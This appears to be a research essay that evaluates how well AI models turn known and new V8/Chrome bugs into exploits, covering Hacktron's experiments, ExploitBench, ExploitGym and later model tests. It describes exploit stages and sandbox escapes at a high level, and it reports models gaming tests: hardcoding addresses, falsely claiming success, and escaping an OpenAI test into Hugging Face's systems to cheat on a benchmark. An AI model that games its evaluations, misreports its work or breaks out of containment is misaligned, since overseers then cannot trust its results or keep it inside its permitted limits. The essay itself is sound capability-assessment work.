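Hacktron's post opens by saying that Pedhapati pointed Claude at Discord's bundled Chrome, but the exploit in the technical part ran in Chrome for Testing, a standalone browser that Google publishes for automated tests. Pedhapati turned off its renderer sandbox to imitate Discord's main window. The build was a slightly earlier release of Chrome 138 than Discord's, and Claude's write-up mentions that Electron arranges memory differently. Handling these differences might have taken only a little extra work, but the test also left out the script-injection flaw in discord.com that a real attack would have needed.

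News coverage left out much of this. *Специалист создал эксплоит для Chrome с помощью Claude Opus* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, names Discord as the target but mentions neither the disabled sandbox nor the flaw in Discord's site, so a reader could easily conclude that $2,283 bought a working attack on Discord's users. Paganini's *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (2026) quotes the sentence about Discord's site but omits that the exploit ran in a separate browser with the sandbox off. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* rightly stresses that an expert guided the model, but it also names Discord's bundled engine as the target.

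Discord paid the researchers behind this exploit $5,000 for an earlier submission. Security.NL's *Beveiligingsonderzoeker laat Claude Opus voor 2.000 dollar Chrome-exploit ontwikkelen* wrongly reports that the payment was for this exploit.

Hacktron's claim that the exploit is "already profitable on the legitimate market" is also doubtful. The claim rests partly on Google's contest for V8 exploits, which pays $10,000 per valid entry. But Hacktron says the contest accepts only exploits for the latest version. This one depended on a sandbox escape that Google had closed about six months earlier, so it could not have won.

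### PostHog's server

The second experiment began when Hacktron's product scanned PostHog's code and flagged the missing renderer sandbox. Harsh Jaiswal, Hacktron's chief research officer, then set out to show what an attacker could do without the sandbox in the way.

The servers ran Chrome 139, about nine major versions behind the current one. Jaiswal picked CVE-2026-7899, a known bug in one of V8's compilers, and combined it with a disclosed V8 sandbox escape closely related to the one from April. This gave him a head start on Pedhapati, who had spent most of his tokens finding a usable bug.

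Opus 4.6 got the whole exploit working in Jaiswal's lab. Against PostHog's real servers, it stalled near the end, when it had to locate V8's record of its own running state, which was in a different position than in the lab. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 during the work, and Jaiswal switched to it. With "plenty of back-and-forth", the new model found the record and ran code on the server. Jaiswal also found it better organised and less inclined to cheat than Opus 4.6. The comparison slightly favours Opus 4.8, since it took over an exploit that was almost finished.

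About 36 hours after starting, Jaiswal could run commands inside one of PostHog's production containers, the isolated environments that run its software. The container held database passwords, encryption keys and other secrets in readable form. He didn't publish what the models cost.

PostHog rated the incident critical and blamed the combination of an outdated Chromium and the missing sandbox. It had planned to turn on the sandbox, which it says would have confined the exploit to the browser process. Its investigation found that nobody had viewed or changed customer data and that only the researchers had used the vulnerability. The incident affected only its US servers.

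PostHog learned of the break-in by luck. Jaiswal was writing his report in a private note on GitHub, a site for storing code, and had pasted in some of the stolen secrets as evidence. GitHub automatically scans for such secrets, and it warned the companies that had issued them. That alert arrived just before midnight UTC on 29 May, and PostHog updated Chromium less than three hours later. An attacker who kept the secrets somewhere else would not have triggered the alert.

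This experiment provides the strongest evidence of the three because the exploit worked on a live system that nobody had set up for a test, and the victim confirmed it.

### Other models on the same exploit

Jaiswal then tested other models on the PostHog exploit in his lab. He wanted one he could rely on every day, because the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest model and the safeguards of commercial models get in the way of such work. He tried Kimi 2.7, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 pro, which are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and Grok 4.5, which is commercial.

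| Model | Corrupted memory | Escaped the V8 sandbox | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi 2.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GLM 5.2 | After a hint | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | Not under normal settings | No | No |

Grok completed the exploit without any hints in roughly an hour and a half. Kimi, the fastest of the open models, could read and write outside the intended memory about 20 minutes after reading the test that V8's developers had published with their fix. Within an hour it had addrof, fakeobj and free access to V8's heap.

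GLM and DeepSeek at first got the bug to work only with a special setting that changes how V8 compiles code and would be off in a real victim's browser. Jaiswal gave both a hint about V8's compilers. GLM then got the bug to work without the setting, but DeepSeek never did and insisted that it was impossible. DeepSeek also failed to build the sandbox escape after Jaiswal gave it the published demonstration, but kept claiming success.

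None of the open models got through the last stage, even with hints. They failed to find V8's record of its own state, the same task that had stopped Opus 4.6 on PostHog's servers. GLM was the most likely to cheat, for example by writing fixed addresses into the test program instead of having the exploit find them. Kimi usually reported when something had not worked.

Jaiswal guesses that the better open models are about level with Opus 4.6 and four months behind the best commercial ones. That seems slightly generous, because Opus 4.6 did finish the exploit in the lab. He reports only one result per model and gave hints at his discretion, so a second round might rank the models differently.

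A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In another of Hacktron's tests, DeepSeek found eight of 15 known vulnerabilities in a web application, while Opus 4.8 found six. Frontier models also seem better than open models at reusing an exploit. Hacktron's *Security research & insights*, an index of the company's posts, summarises a later test in which five models received the same working exploit for another program. The two frontier models got it to work on a new target, but the three open models did not.

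### GPT-5.6 and Chrome 149

Pedhapati's July experiment, described in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, used a newer target and involved less human help. He tested Grok 4.5 and two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Medium and Ultra. OpenAI says the model can delegate parts of a task to sub-agents in Ultra mode.

Each model received the source code of the V8 version in Chrome 149 and a standalone build of the engine with the V8 sandbox enabled. It was instructed to look through V8's published security fixes, build the usual exploit primitives, escape the V8 sandbox and then run a command. Pedhapati modelled these stages on Lee and Brumley's test, ExploitBench.

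Chrome 149 was more current than Discord's engine. It was the version on Pedhapati's own computer, and its successor was due around the end of June under Chrome's four-week schedule. V8's developers had already copied the fix for the first bug into the 149 branch. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who put off an update by a few weeks than about embedders nine months behind.

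Sol Ultra finished in three days and used $1,596.89 worth of tokens. It combined three V8 flaws, all of which had public fixes. In April, Pedhapati had given Claude a disclosed sandbox escape. His July account doesn't mention giving Sol Ultra one, and the model developed its escape from two of the fixes.

The main agent started 74 sub-agents, which wrote about two thirds of the output. Pedhapati had expected the sub-agents to gather information, as they usually do, but Sol Ultra had them build whole parts of the exploit. He ran them all at the same setting as the main agent because a weaker sub-agent might report something false that the main agent would then rely on.

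Like Claude in April, the model could work with only a limited amount of text at a time. The main agent ran out of room 33 times, and each time it replaced its working text with a summary, which removed more than 90 percent of the text on average. It did not lose track of its work, because it had saved the details in reports, test scripts and logs. It also usually tested an assumption before building on it and gave up on an approach when the evidence went against it. Pedhapati saw little sign of most of the six weaknesses he had listed in April.

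The other two models obtained some addresses outside V8's heap but could not read and write memory there at will. Pedhapati stopped them because they were making no progress. By then each had used about a fifth as many tokens as Sol Ultra eventually did, so the three did not have equal budgets. However, he saw Sol Medium repeatedly return to the same failed approaches, which suggests that more tokens alone would not have helped it much. Medium and Ultra are settings of the same model, with the same training, so the gap between them comes from how much computation the model uses and how it divides the work.

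### Was the renderer sandbox on in July?

The renderer sandbox was almost certainly off, although Pedhapati doesn't state the setting. He calls the result a "renderer exploit", and the three flaws are all in V8. None of the steps he describes escapes the sandbox, yet the renderer started Calculator directly. In April he had switched the sandbox off for the same kind of demonstration.

ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026), a summary of reports from two security news sites, says that the exploit launched Calculator from a "sandboxed" renderer. Pedhapati's account does not support the claim that the renderer was sandboxed. The word may come from the V8 sandbox, which was enabled and which the model escaped.

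The following month, an AI-assisted team at the security company XBOW did escape Chrome's renderer sandbox by combining a V8 bug with one in Chrome's code for animated images and one in its crash-reporting program. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how this exploit let a web page in the normal beta version of Chrome open Calculator. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for the exploit.

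XBOW's researchers directed GPT-5.6 Sol closely. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, they chose the targets, checked the model's conclusions and decided which bugs to combine. The work cost about $40,000, some 25 times what Pedhapati spent. But part of that money went into finding three previously unknown bugs, while someone attacking a product with an outdated V8 build could start from published ones.

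### How much help did the models need?

| | April | PostHog, May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Chrome 138 | Chrome 139 | Chrome 149 |
| Model that finished | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8, after Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Time | A week | About 36 hours | Three days |
| Model fees | $2,283 | Not published | $1,596.89 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Plenty of back-and-forth" | "Limited nudges" |
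| V8 sandbox escape | Already disclosed | Already disclosed | Developed from public fixes |
| Renderer sandbox | Off | Off | Almost certainly off |

Between April and July, the fees fell by 30 percent and the number of tokens by about a tenth. Pedhapati's own work fell more, from 20 hours of getting the model unstuck to occasional nudges. He did not count the nudges or describe what he said in them, though, and one good hint at the right moment can save days. He also had three more months of experience with such experiments. Still, it is hard to explain the whole change by his hints and experience, because Sol Ultra had the harder task of developing its own sandbox escape for a newer engine.

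Grok 4.5 took part in both of the later tests, and its results show how much the target matters. It completed the PostHog exploit without hints in less than two hours, but on Chrome 149 it got stuck outside V8's heap and never finished. Chromium's bug tracker contained a demonstrated sandbox escape for the older engine, while the models had to build one from fixes for the newer engine. This may not be the only reason for the different results, since the tests also used different bugs, but it fits where the other models failed. Every model except DeepSeek achieved addrof, fakeobj and access to V8's heap. Their failures came later, when they tried to escape the V8 sandbox or find something in the memory of one particular build.

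It is also unclear who could repeat the July run. OpenAI trains its models to refuse this kind of request and monitors their use. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent of requests in an OpenAI benchmark on exploit chains and similar work, while a version for vetted security professionals completed 95 percent. Pedhapati does not say what kind of access he had, and an ordinary customer might not get far with the same instructions. No company controls access to the open-weight models in this way, but they did not finish in Jaiswal's test.

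### Hacktron's forecasts

In April, Pedhapati predicted that "any script kiddie with enough patience" (an attacker who uses other people's tools without understanding them) would eventually be able to break into unpatched software. None of the experiments tested this, because Pedhapati and Jaiswal are professional exploit researchers who could tell a promising approach from a dead end, and in April that judgement decided the outcome. In the same post, Pedhapati also predicted that small, capable teams will gain more from the models than random attackers will, which fits the results much better.

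By July he was writing that exploit development "is dead" for anyone who can pay for enough computing. He bases this on one successful run and on ExploitBench results in which scores rise with spending. But later in the same post, he expects professional exploit developers to stay relevant as guides to the models, and says only that a model like Sol Ultra "could plausibly" do the same with other software.

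Outside tests support part of his case, Hacktron's finding that GPT-5.6 can get from a fix to an exploit. In one evaluation for Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model had to break out of a program that runs code in isolation. It found a fix that the program's developers had published 55 minutes before the test began and used it to write an exploit for the version that still had the flaw.

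Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the same model, Sol, did less well in OpenAI's own pre-release tests, where it found flaws and built parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack by itself. Irregular also found that it struggled with well-defended targets. These findings are compatible with the July result, because in that case the model had some help and one of Chrome's main barriers was almost certainly missing.

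Pedhapati made his most specific forecast about Claude Desktop, the most up-to-date of the five apps on his computer. In April he was "like 60% confident" that someone could break into it with a few thousand dollars and enough supervision. That attack would also have needed the renderer sandbox escape that he had given up on. XBOW's result makes technical success look more likely than it did in April, but at a much higher price. An attacker would still have to get hostile code into the app.

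## Do the models recall exploits or work them out?

In Hacktron's experiments, most models achieved addrof, fakeobj and access to V8's heap, but failed at later stages. They could have memorised published methods, or they could have worked everything out themselves and found the later stages harder. Researchers have since tested models on more bugs, including some too new for anyone to have written about, and the results differ a lot between models.

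### What would tell recall from reasoning?

Recipe recall includes reproducing the code of a particular exploit seen in training. It also includes remembering a standard technique, such as how to get from a type confusion to addrof, and writing new code to apply it to another bug. Adaptation means working out what to do when the known technique fails.

| Ability | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
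|---|---|---|
| Recall of exact code | Long passages match a published exploit, including details that make sense only on another build | Success on a bug with no published exploit |
| Recall of a technique | The model follows the same plan for very different bugs and fails where the familiar steps end | Success where no published technique works |
| Adaptation | The model diagnoses a failed step and finds a replacement | The model repeats the failed step or gives up |

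A working exploit is little evidence by itself of whether the model recalled it or worked it out, because the code runs the same way in either case. The record of the model's work and the age of the bug both help to answer the question. A model can't have memorised an exploit for a bug that nobody knew about when its training data ended. It could still have recalled the standard techniques, though, since they are years older and may appear many times in its training data.

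### Results on 41 known V8 bugs

For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley gave nine models the same 41 V8 bugs, all reported in 2024 or later. For each bug, a model received the engine's source code, a short description, the fix, several working builds and a debugger, but no exploit. The V8 sandbox was on.

Each model had three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one action. Lee and Brumley credited a model with every ability it showed in any of the three attempts. The table counts the bugs on which each model reached each stage in this main condition.

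| Model | Triggered the bug | Built addrof or a similar primitive | Got outside V8's heap | Ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
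| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the only model to run code. It also cost the most, an average of $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and less than a dollar for the two weakest models. GPT-5.5 came closest among the public models, and on one bug it gained every ability except running code. When Lee and Brumley replaced their own simple agent software with OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 finished the exploit for that bug for $17.80.

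The public models seem to have recalled techniques. They built primitives from type confusions in WebAssembly, where getting from the bug to a primitive takes a few well-documented steps, but none from bugs in the JIT compilers, where an attacker has to work out how several optimisation steps interact and when the engine will compile a function. Mythos Preview's 18 successes don't follow this pattern. Six used WebAssembly type confusions, three used bugs in or near the compilers, and nine used bugs from an older group.

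Some of the public models could do more than the main condition shows. In a second condition, Lee and Brumley's software reminded the models during the attempt, for example, to submit unfinished work or to carry on after stopping early. The reminders contained nothing about V8, yet GPT-5.5 built primitives on 22 bugs instead of 13. It apparently needed no more information about V8 for the extra nine, but in the main condition it had stopped too early or never submitted what it had. The reminders did not help any public model to run code, and Gemini did worse with them.

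### Does a changing memory layout rule out memorised code?

The 41 bugs were public, and people had written about them, so the models might have seen exploits for some of them in training. To guard against this, Lee and Brumley run every submission three times, with the engine's memory arranged differently each time. To test for addrof, their software creates a new object, has the submitted code return its address and checks the result. The correct address changes each round, and a submission gets credit only if it passes all three.

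An automatic check of 615 runs found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, none of which received credit. Lee and Brumley also read some of the transcripts and found that, in the runs that reliably built primitives, the models read the fix, identified the assumption that the faulty code had broken and wrote code to exploit it. They concluded that the models were recalling techniques rather than whole exploits, although they don't claim to have ruled out memorised code in every case.

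The 429 submissions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model that used a fixed address could have read it in its own debugger or guessed it, rather than remembered it from a published exploit. Lee and Brumley's typical example is an obvious placeholder number, which nobody would need to memorise. Most of these submissions were probably bad engineering by models that had not yet learned to work out addresses at run time.

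The changing layouts also don't catch every memorised exploit. They defeat copied exploits that use fixed addresses, but a well-written public exploit works out its addresses while it runs, so that it works more than once. A model that reproduced such an exploit word for word and connected it to the benchmark's checking functions could pass all three rounds.

The transcripts are better evidence, but the instructions given to the models may have affected them. Lee and Brumley told each model that it had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything it thought it knew about one. A model that follows these instructions will read the fix first and won't mention a write-up it has seen, whether or not the write-up influences what it does next.

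One case is much harder to explain by copying. On one bug, Mythos Preview took a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed privately and rejected as too complex to work reliably. The original exploit therefore used a different route, and a model could not have read their conversation. The parts of the route may have been familiar, but Mythos Preview had to put them together and make them work.

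### What happens when a barrier is added?

A second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 real vulnerabilities, 185 of them in V8. For each one, the researchers gave the model an input that triggers the bug, withheld the fix and allowed one two-hour attempt. They first switched off two defences, the V8 sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory. Then they switched both on and repeated the cases that a model had solved.

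| Model | V8 cases solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 38 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 lost all 15 of its exploits and GPT-5.5 lost 24 of 27, as one would expect from models that know the older method well but struggle when it isn't enough. Mythos Preview kept almost half of its exploits. But Wang and colleagues report that the successful agents got past the V8 sandbox with techniques that were already public, so their success doesn't prove that they invented anything. The agents still had to recognise that the exploit needed an extra stage, choose a technique that suited the bug and combine it with the rest of the exploit.

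Mythos Preview's 17 successes are 9 percent of the V8 cases in ExploitGym, compared with 44 percent on ExploitBench. The two figures can't be compared directly, because many of the bugs in ExploitGym came from automated testing, and some of them may be impossible to exploit. The models also had less time on ExploitGym, got one attempt instead of three, and couldn't read the fix.

Neither setting quite matches an outdated embedder. An Electron app from before the V8 sandbox lacks that defence, but its operating system still places programs at random addresses. The results with defences off are therefore too high for such an app, and the results with defences on are probably too low. The app also contains different bugs, because those in ExploitGym date from after the V8 sandbox became a default.

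### Can a judge recognise a copied exploit?

Wang and colleagues tried to rule out recall directly. After each apparent success, another AI agent read the transcript and the exploit and judged whether the model had really used the intended bug. The agent was supposed to reject exploits that used a different bug or reproduced a known public exploit.

To check the judges, two of the researchers assessed 58 of the exploits. One judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 58, and the other's matched on 56. But the researchers only assessed whether each exploit reached the intended bug. A memorised exploit would do that too, so this check doesn't show how well the judges detect copying. A judge also has no access to the training data of the model it is assessing. It can detect a famous exploit, or a finished one that appears without any experiments before it, but it could easily miss one that the model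 had reworked a little.

The judges rejected many exploits. Across the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets, of which 157 counted, and GPT-5.5 broke into 210, of which 120 counted. Wang and colleagues read some of the rejected transcripts and found that the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the intended one. In rarer cases, it had decided that the intended bug was useless and searched for another, sometimes by feeding the program many generated inputs. The researchers add that agents may already have known about other flaws in old versions. The rejected successes may therefore include recall as well as discovery, and an attacker could use either.

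The most informative case is a V8 bug that GPT-5.4 exploited with the defences off. An automated tester reported the bug in October 2025, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 could not have memorised an exploit for it. The example the model received didn't look dangerous, because it crashed only a special developer build and produced a harmless error message in the normal engine.

GPT-5.4 first worked out which feature of the example mattered, then changed the example so that the normal engine read memory it should not have. The next steps were familiar ones. It learned some addresses, forged an object, read memory freely and ran a program. With the defences on, it could no longer run code. The model worked out the start of this exploit, where the bug was new, and used recalled techniques for much of the rest.

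### Did Claude invent a step in Firefox?

Anthropic's Firefox experiment, described in the previous section, also rules out recall of exact code, because Claude Opus 4.6 had found the bugs only shortly before. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) traces one of the model's two successes through the transcript.

Claude's exploit is a very clear example of a model recalling a technique. Claude wrote down the standard sequence of stages as its plan early, while looking at a different bug, and soon afterwards named addrof and fakeobj as the primitives it needed. It kept the plan when it switched to the bug it eventually exploited. There, it needed to make only a small change to the test case it had received, and both primitives then worked on the first try.

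The next step went less smoothly. The usual way to read and write memory freely is to alter a particular kind of object, but Claude concluded that it would need to write memory to do that, which it called a "chicken-and-egg problem". After some exploration, it found that the same bug, applied to a newer kind of WebAssembly object, let it both read and write. It then went back to its original plan. Ben Asher and colleagues describe this as a surprise.

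Another researcher's account makes the detour look less original. Nathaniel Oh uses the same model to look for vulnerabilities, including several in Apple's software. In *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research*, Oh (2026) writes that he immediately recognised the techniques in Anthropic's exploit. In his own work on a different bug in a different browser, Claude had followed the same overall plan and had also used these newer WebAssembly objects to read and write memory, although it reached them in another way.

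Oh concludes that Claude has absorbed a general method for attacking browser engines. His comparison supports this, but it is one person's recollection of his own sessions, written after he read Anthropic's account. Some of his parallels are also loose. He suggests that Claude needed about 350 attempts because the compiler's timing was hard to get right, but Ben Asher and colleagues say they ran that many to be thorough, with different hints about where to look.

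Two sessions could reach the same technique because Claude had read about it, or because the problem has so few solutions that anyone who thinks it through ends up with the same one. Oh suspects that there are few workable strategies. His account can't show which explanation is right, because the same model did the work both times. But the repeated result makes it less likely that the detour was a lucky accident in one of 350 attempts.

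Ben Asher and colleagues also gave the task to Haiku 4.5, two versions of Sonnet and two earlier versions of Opus, and none produced an exploit. These models had presumably read many of the same write-ups as Opus 4.6, so knowing the techniques was not enough. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.6 did better partly because it was more persistent and a better programmer. They also think this bug may have been unusually easy to exploit, since it didn't require arranging memory in an elaborate way or using further exploits to get past other defences.

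Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same environment where Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. The bugs and published techniques were the same for both. Better memory could explain some of the increase but seems unlikely to explain most of it, which also suggests that the models work exploits out rather than just recall them.

### A test with bugs too new to memorise

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench when OpenAI tested it without its usual safeguards. That score means it achieved code execution on bugs where every model had failed in May. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also lists scores of 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5.

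Memorization could have raised these later scores more easily than the May scores. Lee and Brumley had put the benchmark's code online, along with the transcripts of every public model they tested, which include many partly finished exploits for the 41 bugs. A company that collects training data from the web could pick these up unintentionally.

OpenAI built a second test because of "contamination concerns", the risk that a model had seen the answers in training (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The new test contains 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026.

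| Model | Public ExploitBench | 20 bugs from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

Both models did much worse on the new bugs, but this isn't strong evidence that memory had inflated the older scores, because the two tests differed in other ways. In the new test, the agents had to attack official releases of Chrome as well as V8 itself. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so even a perfect model might score below 100 percent. The drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of memory, which could be a good deal smaller.

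The limit on turns also affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled when it ran into fewer limits, and OpenAI regards the lower score as an artefact of the test. In May, Lee and Brumley had found that the public models often got stuck with many turns left, and concluded that a larger budget wouldn't have helped much. A larger budget evidently does help newer models.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the new bugs are harder to explain as recall. It scored 39 percent, which corresponds to about eight of the 20 bugs, and its training data is very unlikely to have contained exploits for so many of them. During the test, it also found two V8 or Chrome flaws and used them in an exploit. Nobody had reported these flaws, so it can't have remembered them.

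For an outdated embedder, though, the scores on old bugs may be more relevant. A chat program with an engine from 2024 contains bugs that people have had two years to write about. If a model does better on those bugs because it remembers the write-ups, an attacker who uses the model benefits too. The new test better measures how well a model reasons, but it understates what the model could do against an old target.

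### Work without a known route

Anthropic's researchers had already turned to undiscovered bugs for the same reason. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model exploits a known vulnerability, it is hard to tell whether the model has a new ability or remembered the solution. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

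Carlini and colleagues nevertheless doubt that memory explains the model's exploits for known bugs, because the exploits it wrote for undiscovered ones were just as sophisticated. In both cases the individual techniques were well known, and the novelty came from the bugs and how the model combined the techniques. They add that most human exploit developers work the same way. Good attackers differ from poor ones in being able to make known techniques work on a target where nobody has used them before, so recalling techniques is not a sign of a weak attacker.

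Models have now found unknown flaws in V8 too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for security work, to find two. One corrupted memory and the other let an attacker escape the V8 sandbox. Google has fixed the first, a high-severity compiler bug. In May, the public models could not build a single exploit primitive from known bugs of that type, even when shown the fix.

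In a test led by OpenAI's experts, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit. When the browser opened a file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI does not name the browser or say how much the experts helped.

Outside testers have seen similar progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted bugs or attack routes. Astra solved 39 percent of challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category. Some of these challenges can be solved with known vulnerabilities, so the scores still reflect some recall.

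The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI had turned off the internet, so the models could not look anything up.

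AISI's description of how the models did it closely matches the definition of adaptation. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this in any earlier simulation. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

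Zero Energy is a Windows network, so the result isn't direct evidence about V8. The conditions also favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. These conditions made the attack easier, but they didn't supply the new methods that the models came up with.

Models can also score well by cheating instead of recalling exploits or working them out. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, which OpenAI later identified as ExploitGym. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities on the way. The incident is a reason to distrust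 high scores from poorly isolated tests, but it is also good evidence that the models could do more than recall known exploits.

### Which models does "recall only" still fit?

The strongest models no longer just recall known exploits. GPT-6 Astra has exploited V8 bugs that were only weeks or months old and has found others by itself. Mythos Preview was already doing more than recall in spring 2026, when it took a route that two experts had rejected. After Wang and colleagues turned on the defences, 17 of its 38 V8 exploits still worked, and its successors score higher.

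GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the boundary between recalling exploits and working them out. In Hacktron's July test it developed a V8 sandbox escape from published fixes, and its specialised version found new V8 flaws. But it does not adapt reliably, succeeding on only about one in ten of the summer's bugs even with looser limits.

"Recall only" is a fair approximation, though slightly too harsh, for the models publicly available in spring 2026, such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could produce the standard plan and often carry out its first half on an unfamiliar bug, but most failed to get past the V8 sandbox without help. However, GPT-5.4 made sense of a misleading example, and Opus 4.6 found a way around a blocked step. In Hacktron's April test, Claude also tried 27 approaches that failed before it produced a working exploit, which it would not have needed to do if it had been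 reciting one.

The description doesn't fit weaker models either, for the opposite reason. Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered some of the bugs in May but built no primitives in the main condition. Their training data very probably covered addrof and fakeobj, but they could not apply it.

Among current models, "recall only" therefore best describes some of the open-weight ones. In July, Epoch AI cited estimates by AISI and Irregular that put GLM 5.2's cyber abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is consistent with GLM's performance on the PostHog exploit, where it needed a hint to trigger the bug and then failed at the last stage. Epoch AI did not yet have good results for Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model that it expected to be somewhat stronger.

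How long this will last is uncertain. Earlier in the year, AISI found that open-weight models had been catching up, but cautioned that this trend did not show whether they would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI now thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

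## Does recall alone give attackers anything they did not already have?

Some open-weight models can do little more than recall known exploits. Whether such a model makes an attacker more dangerous depends on what they could already do with a search engine.

Recall arguably does help attackers. Products with old engines are still in use, and some known exploits work on them. A model can find such an exploit, explain it and put its parts together, so the attacker needs less skill or time even if the model invents nothing.

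The evidence that these products run old engines is strong. The evidence that known exploits work on them is good but incomplete. Attackers have used such exploits on WeChat and Dota 2, but most public V8 exploits probably need changes to work on a given old build. The claim about the model is only partly true of weaker models, which could not finish the PostHog exploit. The claim that attackers save skill or time is the most disputed.

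### If the code is public, why would anyone need a model?

Recall alone gives attackers nothing that people haven't already published. They can look for known V8 exploits in Chromium's bug tracker, on GitHub or on security companies' blogs. The original page is more reliable than a model's memory of it, and it often includes an explanation. The attackers who exploited WeChat in 2021 used public code and had no language model to help them.

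The objection also concerns skill. To attack Discord's users with a V8 exploit, someone has to get a script into the app, avoid security software and do something useful with the computer afterwards. Anyone who can do all this can probably also correct a few values in an exploit, so the model would mostly help people who lack these other skills and would fail even with a perfect exploit.

Some official definitions of AI risk already exclude help that attackers could get elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, which counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The threshold also requires that the model help a moderately skilled person discover new vulnerabilities, so a model that only recalls old ones would not meet it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*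 (2025) uses a broader definition that includes existing threats amplified by AI. Under that definition, a model that makes an old attack easier or more common adds to the risk, even if the full exploit was already online.

### The 2024 dispute over one-day vulnerabilities

Security researchers had much the same argument in April 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents on 15 known flaws in open-source software. "One-day" here means the same as N-day. Most of the flaws were in websites and web software, and none was in a browser engine. The agents could run commands and browse and search the web.

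Given the official description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts, and succeeded in 40 percent of all attempts. The nine other models exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised exploits for them, but it still exploited nine. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws.

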